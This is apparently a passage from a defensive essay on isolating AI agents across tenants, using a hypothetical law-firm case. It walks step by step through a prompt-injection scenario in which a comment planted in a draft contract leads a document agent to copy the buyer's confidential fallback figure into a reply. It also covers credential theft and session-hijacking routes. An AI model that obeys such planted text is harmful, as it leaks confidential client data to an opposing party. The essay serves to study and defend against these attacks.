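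In return, customers take on a good deal of work, including some of the isolation that a hosted service would have provided. In Anthropic's introductory example, the worker runs the agent's commands directly on the host. A test command reports the host's own kernel, which shows that no virtual machine separates the agent's commands from the host. Anthropic does not check the customer's sandbox image, and it leaves the customer to isolate one tool's execution from another's.

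An operator that serves several tenants from its own workers has to take extra care to keep each tenant's data separate. The worker normally deletes its copy of the agent's notes when a session ends, but the copy stays on disk if the worker stops unexpectedly. If Ashdown's and Birch's sessions shared a file system, Birch's agent could then find Ashdown's notes. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace and environment for each group that should not trust the others, so that no key covers both firms' sessions. The operator can also start a new microVM for every session, for example on AWS Lambda MicroVMs, which would add the boundary that the simplest set-up lacks.

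## What an isolated agent can still do with its own permissions

An agent has nearly the same permissions after its sandbox moves to Ashdown and its passwords move to a vault, although these moves change where it works and what a thief could steal. The security argument's second premise was that a workload does only what its owner configured, and its third was that the workload's credentials reach only its own tenant's resources. Both premises are doubtful for an agent, which decides how to use its permissions based on what it reads.

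### Instructions and data in the same text

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares prompt injection to a trick from the 1960s, when anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an American pay phone could make free calls. The network carried its own commands on the same line as callers' voices, so switches responded to the tone no matter who produced it. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but that only stopped particular tricks. The problem ended in the 1980s, when a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel.

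Ordinary software has had similar flaws. A website may ask for a client's name and paste the answer into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. The usual fix is to send the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and to send the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it looks like a command.

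A language model does not keep instructions separate from data. *Agentic AI and Security* explains that a model works by repeatedly adding what should come next to a single document. That document contains the operator's standing instructions, the associate's request, the draft contract and the results of earlier tool calls. Harnesses mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over text from a file. But a model learns this ranking from examples, and no other component enforces it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that operators should treat the model as an untrusted part of the system.

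CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, makes the same comparison with telephones and adds a story about the theatre. An actor slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's script, and the colleague spoke it on set as one of his lines because he could not tell from the page which words came from the playwright.

Schneier also points out that mixing instructions with data is useful. Suppose the draft contract provides that the figures in its third schedule override those in the main text. The associate wants the agent to follow that instruction, and an agent that ignored every instruction in the document would compare the wrong figures. She does not want it to follow a request for other files. Both instructions appear in a stranger's document, and they differ only in whether she would approve of the result.

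Models have become harder to fool since Schneier wrote. Claude, for instance, refused many of Rehberger's attempts in 2025. Schneier expected this kind of progress but did not think it would be enough, because attackers can always write a new attack after developers block the ones they know about.

### Two separations with similar names

When Schneier writes about data and control sharing a path, he is drawing a different distinction from the one cloud companies make between a data plane and a control plane. The control plane of the document agent's service creates microVMs and assigns roles and volumes. The associate's request and the seller's contract both belong to the data plane, because they are part of the work she pays for. Schneier would classify her request as a command and the contract as data, but they reach the model together.

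Perfect separation of the two planes would prevent any program in Ashdown's microVM from creating a machine, changing a role or attaching a volume. A sentence in the contract could still lead the agent to open the wrong file, because opening files is the data-plane work the agent is there to do. Conversely, a faulty control plane could attach Ashdown's volume to Birch's machine even if the model never treated data as instructions.

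### One planted sentence

After her comparison, the associate asks the agent to mark up the seller's draft so that she can send it back to Birch. An employee of the seller added a comment to the draft before Ashdown received it. In the comment, which looks like a drafting convention, the employee asks for a note on the buyer's fallback position beside each changed clause.

1. The harness puts the draft into the context, comment included. The virtual machine has nothing to prevent here, since Ashdown's own user uploaded the file to Ashdown's own session.
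2. The model takes the comment as part of the job and searches for the buyer's fallback position. The search tool adds Ashdown's identifier to the query, as it should, and finds a memo with the lowest indemnity that the buyer would accept.
3. The agent opens the memo. The associate works on the deal and may read it, so the permission check passes. The memo is on an encrypted volume, but the server decrypts an attached volume for any program in the guest.
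4. The model writes the marked-up draft and puts the figure from the memo in a comment on the indemnity clause. The harness saves the draft in Ashdown's folder. The agent has contacted no address outside the allowlist.
5. The associate checks the changed clauses, overlooks the comment and emails the draft to Birch.

The seller now knows how far it can push the buyer, even though every boundary worked. No hostile code ran and nobody stole a key. The secret left through the firm's ordinary email, and the log shows only that an authorised agent opened a permitted file for an authorised user.

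The attack could easily have failed if the model had found the comment suspicious or the associate had read all the comments before sending the draft. But then only the model's training or the associate's judgement would have protected Ashdown. With slightly different wording, the comment could also have led the agent to alter a clause in the firm's templates, and later contracts for other clients would have included the altered clause.

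The second premise held if "configured" refers to the operator's configuration, because the agent stayed within the tools, folders and permissions listed there, but this did not protect Ashdown. If "configured" refers to what the associate wanted, the premise failed. The third premise held in full, because the agent's credentials reached only Ashdown's files.

### Hardy's compiler

Programs were misusing their permissions on behalf of other people long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler that a company offered to customers who bought time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to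 change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had permission from the company and a file name from the customer, but it could not make the operating system check that name against the customer's permissions alone. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

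The document agent is a deputy too. The seller's employee cannot open Ashdown's memo, but the agent can, and his comment gets it to do so. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. The compiler received the file name through a known input, so the system could have checked whose permission covered it. But the agent's model has read the associate's words and the employee's together, and its request for the memo does not record whose words prompted it.

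AWS's security guide for AgentCore covers confused deputies, but the deputy there is AgentCore itself. Without precautions, one AWS customer might get the service to use another customer's role. Operators prevent this by adding a condition to the role that names the account and the agents for which AgentCore may use it. The condition is worth adding, but it doesn't limit what a sentence in a contract can get an agent to do with its own permissions.

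### Credentials within the agent's reach

In the example, the model requested files through the harness's tools, but it can also write a program that bypasses them. AWS warns that any code in an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role. Even if the harness's only tool opens contracts, a program with those credentials can do everything the role allows.

AWS therefore tells operators not to give the role more privileges than the people who can call the agent have, since users could otherwise gain rights by asking the agent to act for them. It also tells them not to use its command-line tool's generated permissions in production, because they are broad and meant for development. Some operators will use them anyway, because a generated role works immediately, while a narrow one takes time to write and breaks the agent if it omits a permission the agent needs.

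According to SC Media, the security research group Zenity Labs found that an attacker could obtain an agent's temporary credentials and use its broad default role to reach other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. Zenity reported this to AWS in December 2025. By February 2026, AWS had changed how AgentCore issues credentials, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. During that time, anyone who obtained a default role's credentials another way would presumably have had the same access.

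Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately said that the role created by AWS's starter toolkit poses a significant risk because it gives access to the memory where agents keep their users' conversations. In September, BeyondTrust reported flaws in AWS's software kit that could expose a role's credentials without breaking the microVM's isolation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*.

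Such defaults would make the third premise false. If the operator had given Ashdown and Birch separate agents in one AWS account and left the default role on both, hostile code in Ashdown's microVM could have read the conversations of Birch's agent through AWS services, even though the two microVMs remained completely separate.

### Short-lived and narrow roles

Operators can make stolen credentials less useful. The 15-minute credentials in AWS's medical design give access to only one tenant's part of the agent's memory, so a thief who took only these could not open Birch's data.

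However, the same microVM also contains the shared role that the deployment's code exchanges for tenant credentials. AWS's sample policy lets that code choose the tenant, so hostile code with the shared role could probably request credentials for Birch. To close this gap, the operator has to make the exchange outside the microVM, in a service that takes the tenant's name from the verified login.

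The value of a 15-minute limit on credentials depends on how fast the attacker works. If copying a file takes a fifth of a second, a program can copy 4,500 files before the credentials expire. Code that stays in the session can also keep requesting new credentials for up to eight hours, as the legitimate code does. The limit helps most against someone who takes the credentials elsewhere or finds them later in a log.

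A role also has to grant the permissions the job requires. The agent can't compare past deals, for example, without permission to read them. But if a sandbox only runs calculations, the operator can leave out the role, as BeyondTrust recommends for code that doesn't need access to AWS.

### A proxy that hides the password

Anthropic did not want to rely on narrow permissions, so it moved credentials out of the sandbox. It explains that in the old design, an attacker who stole a session's tokens could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The damage could have continued after the original session ended. The vault and its proxy prevent this kind of theft.

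But the proxy still carries out the action. If Ashdown's document store were behind such a proxy, the agent would get the memo whether the associate or the seller's comment had prompted the request, because the proxy doesn't receive the reason for a request. In the example, the proxy would have protected Ashdown's password without preventing the leak of its secret.

In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the developer hi120ki reviewed Anthropic's service after its April launch and considered the separation of credentials its best security feature. hi120ki also found that the vault could not narrow a credential's permissions. If a company stored a token for the messaging service Slack that allowed both reading and posting, the token kept both rights. To limit the agent, the company had to request a narrower token from Slack or restrict the agent's tools.

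For tools from outside services, administrators could decide which the agent may use freely, which need the user's approval each time and which it may never use. An agent with no write tools can do much less damage, but it could still have read the memo, and it could not have marked up the draft. Approval would have helped only if the request had looked odd to the associate, and a request to open a memo about her own deal probably would not have looked odd.

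hi120ki also describes a confused deputy that needs no planted text. Anyone with a workspace's API key could use every credential in that workspace. If Bob started a session and named Alice's vault instead of his own, his agent worked with Alice's permissions. An operator that stored both law firms' credentials in one workspace would depend on its own software to attach the right vault every time. hi120ki recommends keeping ordinary users out of Anthropic's console and letting a separate program choose the vault from the user's verified identity.

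### Permissions that follow the user

AWS has published a design that passes the user's identity through the agent to the services behind it, which use it to determine what to release. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's example, in which Sales and Finance staff search a customer database with the same agent. Each employee's login token records their department. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent, and the database returns only that department's records.

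This works well for an ethical wall. If a lawyer whom Ashdown has screened from the sale requests the deal file, or a planted sentence leads her agent to request it, the document store denies access. The agent doesn't have to recognise the request as improper.

Some services enforce the restriction less strictly than others. AWS's document search applies it as a filter at the application level, and AWS recommends separate collections with their own access policies for customers who need stricter isolation. The restriction also depends on identifying the user correctly. AWS documents two ways to tell AgentCore which user an agent is acting for when the agent needs that user's access to an outside service. One is a signed token, whose issuer, signature and expiry date AgentCore checks. The other is a plain string, which AgentCore accepts without verifying it. If the operator copies that string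 from the user's own request, one lawyer can pose as another.

According to Help Net Security, AWS claims that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". That may well be true, but the boundaries would not have helped in the example, because the associate was entitled to read both the draft and the memo. For the litigation contractor who works for both firms under one login, the boundaries would even include both firms' files.

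AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent should inherit at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and that many jobs call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). If the markup session could have opened only the draft and the ten past deals, the planted comment would have failed at step 3.

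But somebody has to choose those files. The associate could select folders before each request, but she might well include the memo, because a good markup depends on what the buyer is willing to accept. Software could choose for her, but it would need to understand the task. If a language model made the choice after reading the draft, the comment could influence that choice too.

At its re:Invent conference, AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. The document agent's operator could use this to split the work between one agent that reads outside documents but has no access to the archive, and another that searches the archive. This would limit what a planted sentence could do directly. But the first agent has to pass on what it found, and its message could include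 the planted sentence.

Separate identities also make the records more useful. Observer reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to record what the agents do. With such a record, Ashdown could at least work out afterwards how the memo's figure got into the draft.

### Rules checked outside the model

Operators can also write rules for an agent's actions and have an ordinary program enforce them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced such a service in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and checks it against rules in Cedar, AWS's policy language. Staff can write the rules in everyday language, and the service converts them to Cedar.

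AWS Greenlight, which entered preview in December, adds mathematical checks of the rules themselves. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) and Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report, describe the process:

1. The operator's team selects material such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
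2. Greenlight translates the rules into logic. It looks for rules that conflict and for combinations of tool calls that would break a rule or reach something off limits. If it finds such a combination, it shows the team a counterexample.
3. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, then accepts or rejects it.
4. AgentCore's gateway, or an open-source sandbox called Strands Box, checks every tool call against the accepted rules. Both work outside the harness, so the agent cannot change the rules.

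Greenlight also blocks every tool and network destination that the team has not approved, so an operator who forgets a rule is more likely to get an agent that can't do its job than one that is unrestricted.

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports how Garman justified the product. He calculated that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If the steps are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This is a good argument against relying on the model's reliability alone. But a rule that blocks a wrong step does not supply the right one, so the agent may stay within its limits and still not finish the work. The calculation also covers only accidents, and an attacker who writes the document can look for wording that makes the mistake likely.

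Computertrends reports that Garman's colleague Shawn Bice called Greenlight one tool among several and said that a proof covers only the rules and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. Garman also claimed that the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Bice's account is more reliable because, as with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a correct proof can rest on a specification that leaves out what matters to the customer.

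Ashdown's case shows how hard it can be to specify the right rule. Barring the agent from opening negotiation memos while it prepares a document for the other side would have stopped the leak, but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and it would also keep the agent from using the memo properly. The firm actually wants a rule against revealing the buyer's position. A program can check a tool or folder name against a list, but it cannot reliably decide whether a paragraph reveals that position, especially if the paragraph never mentions the figure.

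Gateway rules also apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. AWS gives this warning about calls to an agent, but it applies equally to calls from one. If code in the microVM uses the role's credentials to contact a storage service directly, the request bypasses the gateway. An operator who relies on the gateway therefore still needs a role with narrow permissions and network rules that block the direct route. Greenlight does not yet support multi-agent systems, but AWS plans to add that support.

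There is little independent evidence of how well this works. Greenlight is new, and most of the companies that AWS names are still planning to use it. A Forrester analyst told Observer that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider need their own ways to test the controls. She also said that large companies run agents on several clouds and platforms, and that the industry has not fully solved how to govern them together.

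### CaMeL

Schneier hoped that a researcher would someday separate a model's data from its commands. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposed a system that does this in the software around the model. They call it CaMeL and describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. With CaMeL, the associate's original comparison would go like this:

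1. A planning model receives her request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that opens the draft, extracts the indemnity clauses, searches the past deals, compares the clauses and saves a spreadsheet.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a line requires understanding a text, such as extracting a clause, the interpreter passes the text to a separate reading model. The reading model cannot call tools and can only return a value.
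3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, as Hardy called his references.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy, and it refuses the call or asks the user if they don't fit.

A planted sentence in the draft reaches only the reading model. It can't add a search for the buyer's memo to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the draft was opened.

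The labels matter when the plan does include the memo, as it might for the markup. Text that the reading model writes from the memo inherits the memo's label, which allows only Ashdown to read it. If the policy covers documents meant for the other side, the interpreter can stop before saving the text in one. Neither the proxy nor a rule about tool names could have done this, because neither tracks where text came from. But every markup based on the memo gets the same label, whether or not it reveals the figure. The associate would have to approve them all, and people who approve the same request every day tend to stop reading it.

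Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, some of which contain planted instructions. The first version of the paper reported that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with provable security. A revised version reported 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

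The loss of usefulness could be greater for a law firm, because CaMeL has most difficulty when the next step depends on what a document contains. If the associate asks the agent to do whatever the completion checklist from Birch requires, the planning model cannot write the program, because it is not allowed to read the checklist. Letting it do so would bring back the original problem. The associate would have to read the checklist herself and request each item.

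The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions and the movement of data. The reading model still reads the planted sentence and can return a false value, such as an indemnity cap of $50 million where the draft has $5 million. The program would then run as planned and put the wrong figure in the spreadsheet. If the associate trusted that figure, she might advise the buyer to accept a clause she would have rejected after reading the contract.

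## When the control plane itself fails

Even if the document agent makes no mistakes and never follows a planted sentence, the security of Ashdown's documents still depends on the fourth premise of the security argument, that the control plane is sound and assigns everything correctly. The processor keeps the memory of two microVMs apart, but only the control plane's records show which one belongs to Ashdown.

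If those records list Ashdown's volume as Birch's, the hardware enforces the wrong entry as strictly as it would the correct one, giving Birch access and keeping Ashdown out. An operator can give each session its own microVM, but usually runs one control plane for all customers because it needs a central place for logins, billing and updates. An attacker who finds a mistake in the control plane may therefore reach every customer, while one who escapes from a microVM reaches a single host.

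### A request in the wrong session

AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains why AgentCore does not enforce which user owns a session. AWS checks whether the caller may use the agent and whether the session identifier has the right format, but not whether the session belongs to the caller. The caller is often the operator's web application, which sends every user's requests under one identity.

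Suppose the web application keeps each lawyer's session identifier in her browser, and a partner at Birch has obtained the one that belongs to the associate at Ashdown:

1. The partner logs in with his own password and replaces his session identifier with hers.
2. The web application confirms that he is a customer and forwards his question with the identifier from his browser.
3. AWS confirms that the web application may use the agent and that the identifier has the right format.
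4. AgentCore delivers the question to Ashdown's microVM, where the conversation about the draft contract is still in memory.
5. The agent answers him from that conversation.

AWS therefore tells operators never to accept a session identifier from the browser. The web application should look it up from the verified login instead. This takes little work, but the separation between the two firms then depends on ordinary application code, and a bug in the lookup would have the same result as the partner's trick.

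AWS considers it even safer to call the agent under a separate cloud identity for each user or group of tenants, because its permission system then limits which agents each identity can call. But AWS checks permission for the agent, not the session, so this probably separates Ashdown from Birch only if each firm also has its own deployment. Separate identities still make errors easier to find, because AWS's log records the caller and the session together and the operator can search for sessions that two callers have used. If one web application makes all the calls under one identity, every entry shows the same caller.

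A duplicate identifier can do more damage on AgentCore's larger machines, which run in the operator's own account. AWS lets operators put two agents on one of these machines by calling both with the same session identifier, so that the agents can work on the same files. If the operator's software mistakenly called Ashdown's agent and Birch's agent with the same identifier, the two would share a file system with no security boundary between them.

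Responses can go to the wrong customer too. Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* describes a flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for MCP. Each client numbers its messages with a counter, and the server uses that number to find the connection for its response. If Ashdown and Birch shared one connection handler on a server, and each had just sent message number 7, Ashdown's search results could go to Birch. This can happen without an attacker when two customers are busy at the same time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and 1.26.0 as fixed.

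### Credentials that work for every tenant

A service can confirm that a credential is genuine but fail to detect that it belongs to another tenant. This happened in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that companies use to log in to Microsoft 365 and many other products. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, describes a flaw that would have let him act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any company that used Entra ID.

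Microsoft's services used tokens to act on a user's behalf when they called one another. Microsoft signed the inner part, which named the tenant that had requested the token, but not the outer part, which named the user and the tenant to act in. An old interface for managing users checked the signature but not whether both parts named the same tenant. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore worked in other tenants too. The only exceptions were probably tenants in Microsoft's national clouds, which use their own signing keys.

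Each token was valid for 24 hours, nobody could revoke it, and companies' own login restrictions did not apply to it. Reading a company's user records left no trace. Changes to those records were usually logged, but they appeared to be the work of a real administrator.

If Ashdown's lawyers used Entra ID to log in to the document agent, an attacker could have created an administrator account at Ashdown, taken over a lawyer's account and logged in as her. The operator would have received a genuine login from Ashdown, and every later check would have passed.

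Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, it also stopped customers from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but the tokens left so few traces that this is less reassuring than usual. The Stack (2025) calls Microsoft's notice of 4 September "bare-bones", so many customers probably didn't learn how much had been at risk until Mollema's post two weeks later.

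Other credentials are too powerful by design. In July 2026, Wiz's *CosmosEscape* disclosed a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service that also stores data for Entra ID, Teams and Copilot. Customers' queries ran on shared gateway machines, which translated queries written in one of its query languages into program code. The restrictions on this code were too weak to stop Wiz from running its own programs on a gateway.

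No customer's database was on those machines, but the gateway had access to a signing key that could retrieve the main key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. The signing key also gave access to a registry of accounts, where an attacker could have looked up a particular company. Private networks did not help, because the gateway also enforced them.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the attack path within 48 hours. Replacing the design that depended on the signing key took about eight months, until July 2026, probably because so much of the service relied on it. Microsoft says it found no unauthorised activity in its access logs apart from the researchers' tests. Two of the six researchers had found an earlier flaw in the same service. According to Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021), that flaw could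 have given a user another customer's main key.

Operators can make the same mistake within their own accounts. The default role from AgentCore's starter toolkit had permission to read the memory and download the container image of every agent in an account. Unit 42 found the identifier of an agent's memory inside one of these images. With that identifier and the role's permissions, an attacker could read or alter the agent's conversations. The role could also call any other agent in the account, including agents with more privileges. AWS added its warning against using these roles in production after Unit 42 reported the problem.

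### Stores that every tenant can reach

In 2024, Wiz published similar findings about Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that run customers' AI models. Models and training jobs can contain ordinary programs, so Wiz needed only a customer account to run its own code on these services.

Wiz ran code on a Hugging Face machine that built customers' applications. From there, Wiz could read and overwrite every container image in a registry that also served other customers. If the document agent's image had been in that registry, an attacker could have replaced the image. Ashdown's and Birch's next sessions would then have started from the attacker's version, even though each session ran in its own intact microVM.

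Replicate kept many customers' prompts and results in one queue. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that researchers used a neighbouring component's connection to redirect a request in this queue. They received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. For a law firm, a changed answer may be worse than a stolen one, since its lawyers might act on a false figure.

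Wiz's *SAPwned* describes several shared stores at SAP:

- A log system revealed the password for a storage bucket with logs from customers' programs.
- Six file shares, which needed no password, held customers' code and training data in folders labelled by customer.
- An unprotected installation service gave the researchers administrator rights over the whole Kubernetes cluster. With these, an attacker could have read the credentials that customers had stored for their accounts at other cloud companies.

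SAP's main barrier was a network filter, and once the researchers got past it, several internal services accepted their requests without a password. Wiz adds that Kubernetes weakens the separation between control plane and data plane because it connects them through shared identities, shared machines and networks separated only by software.

All three companies fixed the problems. SAP repaired the first flaw in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the repair 12 days later, and SAP finished its fixes in May. Hugging Face began using Wiz's product to scan its systems for such weaknesses, so Wiz gained a customer from its research.

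Similar errors have continued to appear in Cosmos DB and at Google. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the toolkit for Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. The toolkit uploaded models to a storage bucket with a predictable name and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker could therefore intercept a model from another Google Cloud project, replace it and run code in the victim's model service. Google has fixed this too.

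### What comes back from the agent

The operator's programs read an agent's logs, file names and tool results to bill customers, display finished work and diagnose failures. Because the agent produces this material, anyone who misleads the agent can influence what those programs read, so the operator has to treat all of it as untrusted input.

In the medical design from AWS, for example, the operator estimates each clinic's costs from log entries that the agent's program writes. The program runs inside the microVM, so hostile code there could presumably write an entry with another tenant's identifier. Birch might then pay for Ashdown's work. The operator can prevent this by taking the identifier from its own record of the session.

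The danger is greater when a program runs the returned text as code. Wiz gives the example of an application that trusts a model's answer and puts it into a database command. Or suppose a hostile document leads Ashdown's agent to save a spreadsheet under a name that contains web-page code, and the operator's support site displays the name without filtering it. An engineer's browser would then run that code with her access to both firms' accounts. Web developers have long known how to prevent this, but they may not think to filter a log that their own service wrote.

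Filtering doesn't help much if the operator uses an agent to diagnose failures from the logs. An error message from Ashdown's session can contain text that the agent follows as an instruction, and the agent may have access to every customer's logs. The operator can show it one customer's logs at a time and give it no power to change anything, but it will then be slower to recognise a fault that affects many customers.

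AgentCore limits such risks well. Each microVM contains a small server that manages the session and its storage, and the agent's code may be able to interfere with that server. AWS gave the server no access to other sessions, so an agent that takes it over can disrupt only its own session. Wiz draws the same lesson from Cosmos DB, arguing that providers should assume the tenant controls everything inside the boundary and keep powerful credentials outside it.

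### The vendor's access to a customer's account

When the data plane runs in the customer's cloud account, the vendor's control plane needs permissions there. Suppose Ashdown runs the document agent in its own AWS account, on AgentCore's larger machines. Four roles are then involved:

| Role | Purpose | What Ashdown can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Execution role | The agent uses it to do its work | Every permission |
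| Instance profile | AgentCore uses it to collect system logs | Not specified |
| Infrastructure role | AgentCore uses it to start machines and connect them to the network | Permitted networks and machine types, among other things |
| Service-linked role | AgentCore uses it to delete and clean up | Organisation-wide limits do not apply |

AWS limits some of this access itself. For agents that connect to a private network, AWS tags the network interfaces it creates so that the service manages only those interfaces.

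The clean-up role is the hardest for Ashdown to control. When someone deletes a session, AgentCore removes everything that belongs to it, including the persistent volumes. If a control plane error caused AgentCore to delete the wrong session, Ashdown's organisation-wide limits would not prevent the loss, so Ashdown should keep a backup that AgentCore does not manage.

The document agent's supplier would probably want a role in Ashdown's account to install updates. If the supplier had such roles at 300 law firms, anyone who took over its control plane could use all of them. Ashdown would at least have a record, because AWS logs activity in the account where the machines run.

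### Dividing the control plane into cells

A cell is a complete copy of the control plane, with its own database, keys and machines, that serves a fixed group of tenants. If the operator divides 300 firms equally among ten cells, a faulty record in one cell can affect at most 30 of them. If the operator assigns firms at random, the chance that Birch shares a cell with Ashdown is 29 in 299, or just under 10 percent. The operator can instead put known opponents in different cells. It can also test each update in one cell before installing it in the others.

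Cells provide little protection if one credential works in all of them. Cosmos DB had a separate registry of accounts for each region, but the same signing key gave access to every registry. By contrast, separate signing keys probably protected Microsoft's national clouds from the Entra ID flaw.

The cells still need a shared directory that sends each firm's requests to the right cell. The operator can keep this directory simple because it only matches firms to cells, but a wrong entry could still send Ashdown's lawyers to the wrong cell. All cells normally run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw can repeat the attack in each cell where he can open an account. The operator also has to maintain ten databases, keep spare capacity in each cell and move firms when a cell fills up.

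### Checking identity at every layer

If every component checks the user and the tenant for itself, an attacker who gets past one does not automatically get past the rest. AWS's medical design checks the login token when a request reaches the agent and again when the agent calls a tool. But the program behind the tool takes the tenant's name from a separate field that the agent's program fills in. AWS calls this field trusted because only authenticated requests get that far.

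Apparently nothing checks the tenant-name field against the token, so hostile code in Ashdown's microVM could send Ashdown's valid token with Birch's name. A missing check of the same kind caused the Entra ID flaw. The gateway between the agent and its tools could prevent this mismatch by copying the tenant's name from the token into the field.

Repeated checks are inconvenient for agents that work unattended. In AWS's design, a login token expires after an hour by default but a session can last eight hours, so the operator has to either renew the token while the associate is away or let some components accept weaker evidence. The checks also all rely on the same login service, so none of them would have caught a false administrator created through the Entra ID flaw.

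Ashdown can get a more independent check by having its own AWS account and its own deployment of the agent. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes rules that an operator attaches directly to an agent. Such a rule could make AWS reject calls from any other account to Ashdown's deployment, even if the operator's web application mixed up the two firms. But the operator has to maintain a separate deployment for each firm that wants this.

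### Outbound connections and withdrawable keys

Customers can also limit the harm a faulty control plane can do to them. If Ashdown runs an outbound-only worker, as in Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the vendor needs no role in Ashdown's cloud account. But the worker still runs the jobs it fetches, so if an attacker puts a job in Ashdown's queue, it runs inside Ashdown's network. Ashdown can reduce this risk by restricting the worker to certain tools and folders, with settings that the vendor cannot change. Because the vendor's engineers can't log in to repair anything, Ashdown's staff have to install updates and diagnose faults themselves.

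If a supplier's control plane fails, Ashdown can lock the supplier out by withdrawing its key, except from volumes that are already attached. This also stops the firm's own work. The operator has to arrange this in advance, because AgentCore by default encrypts stored data with keys that AWS owns, which Ashdown cannot withdraw.

Ashdown also has to notice that something is wrong. The best evidence is a log of the key's use, kept in Ashdown's own account. Its staff can compare the log with the sessions its lawyers have opened. If they find that someone unlocked the deal files when no lawyer had a session open, Ashdown has a reason to withdraw the key before its supplier has found the fault.
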